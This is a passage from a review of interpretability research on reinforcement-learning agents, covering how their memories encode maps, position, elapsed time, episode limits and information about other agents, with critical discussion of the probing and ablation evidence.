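Wijmans and colleagues next waited until a blind agent reached its goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which they put at the same start with the same goal. The second agent had the same design but its own weights, which the researchers trained on this task without changing the first agent.

One control recipient began with an empty memory, and the other received the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the first agent's route.

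| Agent | Path efficiency |
|---|---|
| First agent | 62.9% |
| Recipient of an empty memory | about 72% |
| Recipient of an untrained network's memory | about 72% |
| Recipient of the trained agent's memory | 85.0% |

The memory accounts for 13 of the 22 percentage points that separate the recipient from the first agent. Part of the remaining difference arises because the researchers dropped every episode in which the first agent had failed, which would by itself raise the first agent's average to about 66 per cent. The 13 points are still a large gain, and the second control shows that training was necessary to produce a useful memory.

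The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return journey from the goal to the start, so it was not merely a list of moves to repeat. The recipient also cut out detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, the first agent made at least one detour in 62 per cent, and the average detour took 101 steps. The recipient sometimes crossed floor that the first agent had never visited. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the recipient's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 metres on the return journey. These distances are little more than one or two steps, which suggests that the recipient mostly cut corners and rarely found new corridors.

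The agent that receives the memory is in effect a very powerful probe, because it is a whole network trained to extract whatever it can from that memory. Its success shows that the memory contained enough information for shortcuts, but not that the first agent used the information in that way. The stronger evidence of use comes from shortening the first agent's own memory.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the recipient's position and heading readings, leaving it only the transplanted memory and its previous actions. It had to keep track of its movements and allow for any collisions, and it often reached goals up to five metres away. This comes closer to self-location than the main experiment, since the agent had to estimate its position. However, the researchers had retrained it for this task with an extra reward for turning towards the correct route, so the result does not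 show that the original agent kept such an estimate.

### A map or a remembered route

A separate network could also draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory. The network marked each small square within 2.5 metres of the agent's route as free or blocked. The predicted plans scored an average of 32.5 per cent with the trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent with an untrained network's, on the same overlap measure that Rezvani and colleagues used for silhouettes. When the agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

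The agent could not have detected that second wall without touching it. The drawing network had learned from many houses that walls often come in pairs, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory alone is not enough for such predictions. A remembered route may supply much of the rest of the drawn map, because anywhere the agent has walked must be free of obstacles. The overlap scores therefore do not show that the memory contains a map separate from a record of the agent's movements. The researchers define a map broadly, as any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and leave open how the network stores it and whether it has grid-like units.

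Positions on a detour were harder to recover from the memory than positions on the rest of the route, and the researchers conclude that the agent forgets its detours. They think this partly explains why a recipient takes shortcuts. But detours could be harder to recover even if the agent remembers them, because a network trained to reduce its average error tends to do worse on unusual stretches of a path. A recipient would also avoid a detour if the memory recorded it as a dead end.

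### Agents that can see

There was little evidence of a map when the agent had a depth camera. The trained agent's memory produced slightly worse floor plans than an untrained network's by the overlap measure (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but better ones by a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). A transplant could not resolve the question, because sighted agents already navigate so well that a recipient has almost no room to improve. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the experiment provides no convincing evidence either way.

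They conjecture that an agent builds a map only if the task has no easier solution. A blind agent that forgets a wall may walk into it again, whereas a sighted agent can look. The same reasoning fits the agents in the I-shaped maze, which performed well without telling similar-looking arms apart. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of vision, since the sighted agent also had a different network and moved through a different set of houses. The untrained control may also have been harder to outperform, because even a network with random weights passes some of the camera's input into its memory.

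A smaller comparison is consistent with the conjecture. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), an agent with a memory modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, came to visit places with conspicuous landmarks and to follow habitual paths from different starting points. An LSTM agent with richer visual input had fewer such shared paths because, according to the paper, it could more easily find the goal by sight.

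If vision removes a sighted agent's need to remember a layout, designers might restore that need by having a blind agent rely on the sighted agent's memory. *Learning with a Mole* (2023; ICLR 2024) takes this approach. A sighted agent builds up a memory as it moves, and a blind auxiliary agent makes short trips from points along the route with that memory as its only guide to the scene. Training adjusts the memory so that the blind agent can navigate with it. Probes indicated that this memory was suited to finding routes rather than reconstructing the scene. The paper also reports that the method significantly improved performance in tests with a physical robot in an office building.

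A memory can therefore help an agent navigate without containing an accurate floor plan, and failing to decode one does not show that a sighted agent remembers nothing about its surroundings. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a sighted agent might store a sparse network of connected places and use vision for the details. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a sighted agent on a fast-moving physical robot over 262 episodes. They found elements of the scene's structure in its memory, along with somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon.

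Designers can also give the memory a spatial layout from the start. The legged robot in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) explores using a memory arranged as a grid of cells. At each step it retrieves the cells around its estimated position, updates them and leaves the others unchanged. Because the layout is built in, a map-like pattern in this memory would not be evidence that networks form maps on their own. The robot also needs an estimate of its own position before it can read from or write to the grid.

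### Position in a small room

The blind agents received their position as an input. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent would encode its position when it had to infer where it was. They were interested in the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that a basic form of consciousness requires a model of the self, a model of the world and a representation of how the two relate.

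The agents played simplified versions of the computer game NetHack. Each agent moved around a room of 15 by 15 squares, earning one point for reaching a staircase and losing 0.001 points for every step. The start and the staircase were in new random places each time. Some rooms contained monsters, others contained hidden traps that teleported the agent to a random square, and others were dark and had both.

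In the first experiment, the agent had no recurrent memory but received the whole map, with its own symbol on it. Linear probes predicted its row and column with only about 9 per cent accuracy in the room with traps, where guessing would score 6.7 per cent. The input contained the position, so a low score from a simple probe does not always mean that the information is absent.

In the later experiments, the agent had an LSTM and saw only a small square window around itself. The researchers left out positions near the edges, where a visible wall would have revealed its location. The table shows the accuracy of the best probe, a small three-layer network that read the LSTM's memory cells.

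| Room | 5-by-5 window | 3-by-3 window |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Teleportation traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Dark, with monsters and traps | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Nominal chance | 9.1% | 7.7% |

These scores are well above nominal chance, and the current view can explain little of them in the plain room, where most open squares look the same. Tracking its movement across open floor would be a simple form of path integration, but the network did not receive its previous action, so it would have had to rely on its own choices being predictable. It could have corrected its estimate each time it met a wall.

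The scores may overstate how fully the agent's memory records its position, because the researchers scored rows and columns separately. If the figures average the two, an agent with the smaller window whose memory held its column perfectly and nothing about its row would score about 54 per cent. An agent that had recently left the west wall could be in that situation.

Nominal chance also assumes that the agent visits every row and column equally often. The researchers took their data from the agents' own runs, and an agent searching for a staircase it cannot see may favour some rows or columns. The accuracy of a constant answer would have been a better baseline. The paper also has no untrained-network control for the recurrent agents.

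Differences between the rooms are hard to interpret. With the larger window, position was easier to decode from agents in rooms with monsters or traps than from those in the plain room, but with the smaller window it was easiest to decode in the plain room. The paper's standard deviations are nearly all below one percentage point, but they come from retraining the probe ten times on the same agent's activations, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained the agent.

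Immertreu and colleagues conclude that the agent can form rudimentary models of the world and of itself. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that the agent's memory contained some information about its position. The researchers made no interventions, so there is no evidence that the agent used this information to steer. For future work, they suggest altering the activations that encode position to see whether the agent's route changes.

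It is more doubtful that the information amounts to a self-model, because position is a relation between an agent and a room, and a model of either could include it. The researchers write that future work will have to distinguish self-models from world models. They define a self-model as something that processes the agent's perceptions of its internal state. But they had removed the part of the standard network that reads the game's status line, so the agent had no direct reading of its health, for example. They also state that their results are not evidence of consciousness.

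The teleportation traps could have provided a sharper test because they change the agent's position without the agent moving itself, as in the experiments on desert ants. If the memory adds up the agent's choices, the decoded position should stay near the trap at first and move to the new location only after the agent meets a wall or another clue. The overall accuracies do not show whether this happened.

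### Foraging in a large arena

ForageWorld, the foraging task by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, has a much larger arena than these rooms, with food, water, obstacles and predators in a new arrangement each episode. The agent receives readings of its own health, food, water and energy, but not its position, and earns more reward when more of those readings are above half. To survive, it has to remember where it found food and return after the supply has recovered.

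The trained agents began each episode with loops that started and ended near the centre of the arena and covered a new direction each time. Later they moved more directly between places where they had found food. The reward did not specifically encourage exploration, so the loops emerged from the need to survive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the loops with the search paths of ants and bees.

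The position signal, by contrast, depended on extra training to output position. In the main experiments, which included this training, a linear probe could recover the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. When the researchers removed the training, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this to mean that reward alone did not lead the network to encode the agent's position.

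That conclusion may be too strong, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form. The contrast with the small rooms is still informative, because an agent in a 15-by-15 room is never more than a few steps from a wall it can use to correct its position estimate, while errors in a 96-by-96 arena can build up for much longer. The agent may also gain little reward from tracking exact coordinates if it can recognise useful places when it comes near them.

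Removing the extra training had little effect on how the agents moved, so their loops and return visits do not seem to require the kind of position signal that the probe detects. The agents did perform worse in large arenas, but not in small ones. They may have used the position signal to cover long distances, or the extra training may have improved learning more generally, as auxiliary losses often do. Deleting the position signal from a trained agent's memory, without retraining the agent, would help to separate these explanations.

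The prediction of future positions is weaker evidence of planning than Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest in an April 2026 account of the work, where they describe it as a strong indicator. The agents slept for about a quarter of their steps and often returned to the centre, so their current position already helped predict where they would be next. If an agent is far to the east and usually comes back, a probe can predict westward movement without detecting any plan. A stricter baseline than average movement would predict future positions from the agent's true current position and recent direction. Any accuracy beyond that baseline would be better evidence of planning.

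The same caution applies to the analysis of which food patches the agents chose. A statistical model of 7,978 choices by five agents showed that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, which are the food in this task. They tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. This suggests that the memory held facts about particular places. However, the statistical model did not include the distance to each patch, and a recently visited patch is often nearby. The agents also slightly preferred patches where their own position estimates had been less accurate. The researchers suggest that the agents may have been trying to reduce their uncertainty. That would require an internal signal of how reliable the estimate was, and the choices alone do not show that the agents had one.

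## Elapsed time and episode limits in reinforcement learning agents

Time can be part of an agent's situation, just as position can, because the best action in the same scene may depend on how many steps are left. Suppose the grid-world robot now loses half a point for every move and gains one point for every step that it begins on the charger. It starts at (2, 2), six moves from the charger. With 300 steps left it should set off, because it loses 3 points on the six moves and gains 294 over the remaining 294 steps. With three steps left it cannot reach the charger in time, so it should stay put.

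A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current state on. Suppose half the robot's runs from (2, 2) last 300 steps and half last three, and nothing it observes shows how long the current run will be, so it has to act the same way in both cases. If it sets off, it earns 291 points in the long runs and loses 1.5 in the short ones, so V(2, 2) settles at the average, 144.75, which is badly wrong for both. A value function that also receives the time left can give 291 with 300 steps left and 0, the return from staying put, with three.

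### Real limits and training cut-offs

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task from those that only divide training into shorter runs. If a robot must gather as much as it can before a door closes, the limit is part of the task. A robot learning to walk indefinitely has no such limit, but its engineers may still reset it every few hundred time steps so that it experiences more varied situations.

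The distinction matters because many algorithms learn values by bootstrapping, which means using the estimated value of the next state to correct the estimate for the current one. Let *r* be the reward, *s′* the next state and γ the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the limit belongs to the task, the target for the current estimate is

*r* at every ending, including the time limit;
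*r* + γV(*s′*, time left − 1) at all other steps.

If the limit is only a training cut-off, the target is

*r* when the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls over;
*r* + γV(*s′*) at all other steps, including the cut-off.

Suppose the grid-world robot earns a reward of 1 for each step on the charger, and γ is 0.99. If it could stay there for ever, the value of that state would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct target at a training cut-off is then 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as at any other step. If an engineer mistakes the cut-off for a real ending and sets the target to 1, the network averages targets of 1 and about 100 for states that look identical. If the episode really does end at the limit, 1 is the right target for the last step, but the value function needs the time left as an input to distinguish that step from earlier ones.

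Pardo and colleagues built several small tasks to show what agents lose without information about time. In one, an agent can stay in state A for no reward or jump to state B for one point, after which it loses a point at every remaining step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent with no information about time cannot learn this policy, and the best it can do is never jump.

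In another task, a car stuck behind a slow queue has to reach an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one slot with probability 0.8, but causes a collision that ends the episode with probability 0.1. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't reached the exit, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. Overtaking at once succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. An agent that received the time left learned to adjust how much risk it took to the remaining time and distance. Agents without this information settled on various fixed mixtures of the two actions.

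The researchers then added the time left, as a single number, to the inputs of agents controlling simulated bodies. This made training more stable and improved performance on several tasks. A one-legged hopping robot with a 300-step limit learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance and would have made it fall if the episode had continued. The same robot without the countdown did not learn to do this. The contrast is good evidence that the agent used the countdown, but the agent did not have to keep time, because the designers did so for it. (Language-model agents may receive similar information in words, as a budget or a deadline.)

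With correct bootstrapping at training cut-offs, a hopping robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Under this rule, reaching the cut-off doesn't change the reward the agent expects, so training gives the agent no incentive to encode how many steps remain. Training in 200-step episodes is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents the limit.

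Pardo and colleagues also note that agents without a countdown often perform fairly well. The agent's observations may contain clues to the time, such as the distance travelled, and recurrent memory may help it track time. If the limit never changes, an agent could simply measure the time since the episode began.

### Clocks inside and outside the network

A recurrent network can track elapsed time with a single unit whose activity decays at a known rate. If a flash sets the unit's activity to 1 and the activity then shrinks by 10 per cent at each step, an activity of 0.59 means that five steps have passed since the flash.

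Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested whether agents would learn to use such signals. Their agent looked at a simulated screen and acted by moving its gaze. A red cue flashed, and a yellow one followed 10 to 100 frames later. The agent earned a reward if its wait before looking at a green target was close enough to that interval.

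An agent with an LSTM learned to reproduce time intervals almost perfectly and also reproduced intervals it had not met in training. The main pattern in its memory activity rose steadily between the two cues marking the interval, then fell at a similar rate and returned to its starting level when it was time to act. This works like counting up to 60 and back down to zero. The researchers did not alter this activity to see whether the agent would act earlier or later, so the evidence that the agent relied on it is indirect.

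The LSTM may have been able to produce the signal without training. When Deverett and colleagues gave it random weights and froze them, training only the rest of the network, the agent learned the task equally well. The LSTM's random memory must already have changed over time in a way that later layers could learn to use. *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, by Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), reports that agents with frozen memories failed in a three-dimensional maze where they had to judge whether an interval was long or short. Ordinary LSTM agents also failed in the maze, so the result does not show that freezing the weights caused the failure. The LSTM agents learned simpler tasks, but how fast they learned depended on the length of the intervals. Agents with Kabir and colleagues' own memory design, which represents the past on a logarithmic scale,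 learned at about the same speed for short and long intervals.

Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent with no recurrent memory. It still learned, but more slowly and less accurately. After the red cue, its gaze followed nearly the same path every time. When the yellow cue appeared, the gaze left this path and followed another one to the target. The longer the first interval, the further the gaze had travelled and the longer the second path took. The agent could see where it was looking, so its gaze position showed how much time had passed.

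The grid-world robot could do the same by walking east from the west wall, one square per step. When it reaches column 4, three steps have passed, and if it can see its column, it can work this out without memory. Deverett and colleagues compare their agent with rats that learned to time an interval by performing a fixed sequence of movements. A probe on such an agent's network would probably recover elapsed time, but so might a probe on the image it receives. Holding the agent's gaze still during the interval would be a useful further test, because it would remove this external timing cue but leave any internal timing mechanism intact.

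Designers can also build in a clock that depends on the surroundings. In *Teaching robots to perceive time*, Lourenco, Wahlberg and Ventura (2019) had a simulated robot estimate the time between two tones from how much its laser readings had changed. They supplied the statistical method, so its success is little evidence about whether agents develop timekeeping by themselves.

### Time cells

Neuroscientists have found "time cells" in animals' brains, each of which is most active at a particular moment after an event, and "ramping cells", whose activity rises or falls steadily. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, looked for both in LSTM agents trained on two tasks, only one of which required measuring time. In that task, the timing task, the agent saw two signals, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, and had to choose the longer one. In the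 memory task, it had to remember for 40 steps whether a signal had appeared on the left or the right, and then choose the other side.

Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks. But almost every unit in untrained networks met the definition of a time cell, much as the decaying unit above would carry information about time without training. Time cells are therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to keep time. Ramping cells are somewhat better evidence that training matters, since untrained networks had none and agents trained on the timing task had more than agents trained on the memory task.

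The memory task may produce ramping cells because the agent also has to learn a value function. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of one point is worth 0.67 when it is 40 steps away and 0.99 when it is one step away. To estimate value accurately during the delay, the network must encode how near the reward is. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents with separate recurrent networks for estimating value and choosing actions. Time cells and ramping cells appeared in the value network, while units in the action network mostly oscillated and almost none ramped. Many of these agents failed to learn the task, so the comparison covers only the ones that succeeded.

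Elapsed time was also easy to decode when the agent did not need it. In *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Huang, Lin and Richards (2022) decoded it with 99.56 per cent accuracy while the signals were on the screen. Their decoder also worked during the pause between the signals, which was always the same length and did not affect the answer.

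In the 2023 study, a decoder trained on correct trials was just as accurate on trials where the agent chose the wrong signal. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent's encoding of time is separate from its judgement of duration. Their result does show that encoding time accurately is not enough for a correct answer, but the agent may still have used that encoding in its judgement. It also had to remember the first duration and compare it with the second, and a mistake at either stage could have produced a wrong answer.

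Switching off time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units reduced performance by similar amounts, which suggests that no special group of units was responsible for timing. This test is fairly weak, however, because a large share of all units met one of the definitions, so a random selection would usually have included many time or ramping cells. By contrast, *Emergent Time-keeping Mechanisms* (2025) found that some units mattered more than others in an agent that had to mark the same interval repeatedly. Units that oscillated strongly at a frequency matching the interval had the most influence on the agent's actions.

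When Lin and colleagues let the agent move during the delay of the memory task, its units still looked like time cells. But shuffling the time labels in the analysis no longer significantly reduced the information the units appeared to carry, whereas shuffling the agent's locations did. A unit that seems to respond to the tenth second may instead respond to the place where the agent usually is by then.

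### Hidden oven timers

*Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, August 2026) uses a simple cooking game designed to remove such clues. The agent puts an onion in an oven, waits for the soup to cook and carries it to a counter, which earns one point. In the basic task, the oven has a hidden timer of 4 to 24 steps, and nothing on the screen shows when the soup is ready. An episode ends with the delivery or after 200 steps.

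An agent can solve this task without any sense of time. Suppose the soup takes 12 steps to cook. One agent tries the oven at every step, fails until step 12 and then takes the soup. Another waits for 12 steps and tries once. Both deliver at the same moment and earn the full point, because early attempts are not penalized. Trying at every step also has an advantage, since it works for any cooking time.

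The researchers therefore measured the "first oven check", the timer reading at the start of the unbroken run of attempts that ends with the agent taking the soup. The agent that checks constantly scores 0, and the one that waits scores 12. An agent that tries the oven at step 3, steps away and then tries at steps 10, 11 and 12 scores 10.

Pednekar and colleagues compared a network without recurrence, an LSTM and a CTRNN (a recurrent network modelled more closely on biological neurons). The network without recurrence scored close to zero for every cooking time. Recurrent networks with 125 or 256 memory units waited longer when the soup took longer to cook, although the reward did not favour waiting over checking. Because the reward gave agents no reason to wait, a score of zero does not show that an agent cannot keep time.

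A second task is a better test of ability. The oven cooks for either a short or a long time and shows when the soup is ready. The agent must take the soup to one counter after a short wait and to another after a long one. It cannot tell how long the oven has been on by checking it repeatedly. The researchers trained each network on 14 pairs of durations.

| Network | Runs that learned to deliver soup | Of those, runs that learned to judge duration |
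|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 100% | 8.3% |
| LSTM, 8 units | 22.2% | 100% |
| LSTM, 125 units | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 256 units | 100% | 97.9% |
| CTRNN, 8 units | 16.7% | 100% |
| CTRNN, 125 units | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 97.9% | 93.8% |

Recurrence clearly helped when the memory was large enough. The perfect scores for the smallest recurrent networks are based only on the few runs that learned to deliver soup at all. Agents without recurrence may have occasionally succeeded by moving in a regular way while they waited and using their position as a clock, like the agent that timed intervals with its gaze.

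Recurrent agents could also use a routine of actions as a clock. To check for this in the basic task, Pednekar and colleagues counted how many different sequences of actions each agent performed while it waited. The larger recurrent networks used many, which the researchers take as a sign of an internal estimate of elapsed time. The inference is plausible but indirect, since an agent could have several routines that each serve as a clock, and the researchers did not examine the networks' internal activity.

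When several ovens ran at once, agents had more trouble timing the ones the game switched on than the one they had started themselves. This may be because the game's ovens started at unpredictable moments, when the agent could be busy elsewhere. An agent's own actions might also be useful starting points for timing.

Like people, the larger recurrent agents became gradually more likely to choose the "long" counter as the cooking time increased. But the duration they were equally likely to call short or long followed the geometric mean of the two waits, while in published experiments with people it tends to follow the arithmetic mean. For waits of 3 and 24 steps, the geometric mean (the square root of 3 × 24) is about 8.5 and the arithmetic mean is 13.5. In the basic task, no network showed all the regular patterns of error found in human and animal timing. The comparison used earlier experiments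 with other tasks, so people playing Chronocooked might behave differently.

### Tracking an interval and expecting an end

An agent that can time an oven does not necessarily represent that its own episode will end. The timer belongs to an object in the room, and the agent can keep acting after it runs out. Chronocooked episodes have a 200-step limit, but a successful agent normally delivers its soup long before then and has little reason to track the limit. The gaze task required the agent to measure the time between events on the screen, and the reward did not depend on how much of the episode remained.

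The clearest evidence about episode endings comes from Pardo and colleagues' agents, which changed their behaviour near the time limit when they received a countdown. They could use information about the end but had not worked it out for themselves. The value networks that Lin and colleagues studied come closer to doing so. Each episode of the memory task ended with the choice that earned the reward, so a signal that the reward was near also indicated that the end was near. But the delay always lasted 40 steps, so a count of the steps since it began would have contained the same information.

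This problem arises whenever all episodes have the same limit. In a 50-step episode, three steps remain after step 47, so a probe cannot distinguish a code for elapsed time from a code for time left. Varying the limit would make the two distinguishable. In the grid world, a coloured light at the start of each episode could signal a limit of either 30 or 60 steps. Ten steps remain after step 20 of a short episode and after step 50 of a long one. If the network encodes the time left, a probe trained on short episodes should give the same reading at both moments, and editing that code should change whether the robot sets off for the charger. None of these studies ran such a test on an agent without a countdown.

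Even a successful test would not show whether the network represents the end of an episode as something that happens to the agent. A robot whose charger switches off for good at step 50 loses the same future reward as a robot whose episode ends at step 50, so training on reward alone does not require a network to represent the two differently. Pardo and colleagues also treat a real time limit as part of the environment in their formal account.

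## Self and other in agents trained among other agents

A network that controls the only agent in its world doesn't need to distinguish that agent from others. Suppose instead that one network controls both of the identical grid-world robots, A and B, and chooses each robot's action from the same overhead picture. A is at (2, 2), B is at (4, 2), both face east, and the charger is now at (3, 2). "Advance" moves A onto the charger and B away from it, but the network receives the same input for both robots and so computes the same output. To choose the right action for each, it needs information about which robot it is controlling.

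Designers usually tell the network which robot it is steering. They can centre each robot's picture on that robot, add an agent number to the input, or mark one robot's location as "self". They can also let the robots share weights but give each its own recurrent memory. Two memories that start empty and receive identical inputs stay identical, but they soon differ if the network chooses actions partly at random and each memory records its own robot's last action. If one memory records "advance" when the picture shows that only robot A advanced, the network could learn to match the recorded action to the movement, much as the robot Nico matched moving regions to its motors.

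### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents that won more games of Capture the Flag than strong human players did (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two teams of two compete for five minutes on a randomly generated map. A player scores by taking the opponents' flag and carrying it home while its own team's flag is safe there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its base. Each agent received its own first-person view, with its team and the status of the flags shown on screen, so it did not have to work out which player it was.

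The game's standard scoring gives an agent a reason to distinguish its own actions from its teammate's. An agent gets six points for capturing a flag and five when a teammate captures one, and one point for picking up a flag but none when a teammate does. Jaderberg and colleagues' main agents instead started with randomly scaled rewards for 13 such events, and an evolutionary procedure adjusted those rewards to win more games.

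The researchers fitted linear probes for 40 yes-or-no questions, each at five moments from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. Some questions were about the agent itself, such as whether it was carrying the flag or was about to enter the opponents' base, and others were about its teammate, such as whether the teammate had recently been in view. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" moment above a random "no" moment, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 per cent for the main agent and 70 per cent for an agent trained only with copies of itself.

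Information about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later by information about tagging and the teammate's situation. An agent starts each game at its own base and can score without its teammate's help, so facts about its base are easy to observe and immediately useful. The order therefore does not necessarily mean that agents learn about themselves before they learn about others.

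After 45,000 games, information about whether the agent's teammate held the flag was spread over many units in the agent's memory. By about 200,000 games, a single unit encoded it and was active only when the teammate held the flag. The memory therefore distinguished the teammate holding the flag from the agent holding it, which is closer to a distinction between self and other than a position signal is.

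The agent may not have needed to infer this from its teammate's behaviour, though. The screen showed the flags' status, and the network received its previous reward as an input. If the agent's reward for "teammate picked up the flag" had a distinctive value, the agent could have detected the event from that alone. A probe on the screen image and recent rewards would show how much the memory added. The unit appeared at roughly the stage of training when agents often followed their teammates, which is consistent with their using it to follow, but the researchers did not test this by switching it off.

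### Predicting others with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that work out what another agent wants by asking what they themselves would want if they had acted that way. Each agent has a goal that the other cannot see. To choose its own action, it computes

*f*(state with own location marked as self, own goal, estimate of the other's goal).

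To interpret the other agent, it uses the same network with the same weights but swaps the roles:

*f*(state with the other's location marked as self, estimate of the other's goal, own goal).

This second calculation predicts what the other agent will do. After the other agent moves, the method adjusts the estimated goal to make that move more probable and leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose the other robot is heading for either the north-east or the south-east corner. From the other robot's position, the agent's own policy would go north with probability 0.8 given the north-east goal and 0.1 given the south-east one. If the other robot goes north, the prediction error, −log(probability), is 0.22 for the north-east corner and 2.30 for the south-east one, so the update shifts the estimate towards the north-east. In most of the experiments, the agent made ten updates after each move.

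In one test, two agents collected coins of three colours on an 8-by-8 grid. Each had its own target colour, and both received the same reward:

(coins of A's colour)² + (coins of B's colour)² − (coins of the remaining colour)².

The agents that inferred goals collected significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the remaining colour. Three kinds of comparison agent did not distinguish between the two colours, although two of them had trained to predict the partner's next action and were right about half the time. In a competitive game where only one agent could gather the items it needed, the goal-inferring agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the same three kinds of agent.

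Their advantage was smaller in a game where one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent can interpret a partner's moves in this game only after it has learned to play both roles itself. Across the three games, agents settled on the correct goal in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. In the coin game they did so in about 75 per cent. Guessing among three colours would be right 33 per cent of the time, or 50 per cent if partners never share a colour.

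These results are good evidence that the agents used their estimates, because the estimate is an explicit input to the policy and agents with it collected different coins from agents without it. They are weaker evidence about self-representation, because the designers supplied the change of perspective by moving the "self" mark from one agent's location to the other's. The weights contain a policy for whichever agent is marked and need not refer to any particular agent.

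The method also assumes that the other agent acts as the observer would. If a robot towing a trailer takes a corner wide, an observing robot without a trailer may infer the wrong destination. Raileanu and colleagues suggest future work on cases where this assumption fails. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a more recent paper on inferring other agents' intentions.

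### Shared activity in mice and artificial agents

Another approach is to record two interacting agents at once and compare their internal activity. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, did this with pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents. For each pair, they looked for two weighted sums, one of each agent's activity, that rose and fell together as strongly as possible. They then repeated the search to find other, independent pairs of sums. Each sum that passed a test against time-shifted data is a "shared dimension", and the remaining activity is "unique" to one agent.

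The researchers recorded from a part of the mice's prefrontal cortex involved in social behaviour. Shared dimensions accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in neurons that release the inhibitory transmitter GABA, and about 5 per cent in another class of neurons. The shared dimensions disappeared when a divider separated the mice. The mice's coordinated movements explained only part of the shared activity, which also reflected each mouse's independent actions.

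The artificial agents were a chaser and an explorer, each with its own 256-unit recurrent network. Both earned rewards for visiting new tiles, and the chaser also earned them for colliding with the explorer. In a non-social version, the researchers removed the collision rewards and each agent's view of the other. The trained social agents had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social ones. Seeing the same things did not simply account for the difference, because non-social agents that could see their partners still had almost no shared dimensions. Taking identical actions did not account for it either.

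A classifier could also use a social agent's network activity to decode whether its partner was approaching or escaping. The chaser's network carried more information about its partner than the explorer's did, and chasers whose networks carried more of this information had more collisions.

The researchers then removed the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions just before its network computed an action. For one dimension, the calculation is

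new activity = old activity − (old activity · *v*) *v*,

where *v* is a vector of length 1 pointing along that dimension. If two units have activities (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2 and the new activity is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. After the removal, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away from it. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen variation had no significant effect of this kind.

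This is strong evidence that the chaser used the information in those dimensions, but not that its performance depended on their being shared. The chaser has no access to the explorer's network. If both networks encode the distance between the two agents, their activity will vary together, and removing that information from the chaser's network will impair its chasing whatever the explorer's network contains. In the mice, shared activity reflected the behaviour of both animals, while unique activity mostly reflected an animal's own behaviour, so the division into shared and unique activity is also not a division into other and self.

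In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, senior author Weizhe Hong says the work suggests "a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system" processes social information. That claim is broad for evidence from one region of the mouse brain and small networks in a few simulated tasks. A simpler explanation of the similarity between the mouse brain and the networks is that any system that must respond to a partner has to track that partner.

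*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to cooperation. Pairs of mice learned to poke their noses into ports within 0.75 seconds of each other, and artificial agents trained on a similar task. According to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*, both learned to wait for their partners, and information about the partner became more important as coordination improved. Disrupting cooperation-related units in the artificial agents sharply reduced their performance. These results again show that agents use information about a partner, but they do not show that agents represent themselves in comparable terms.

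### Mirror units in a frog-and-toad game

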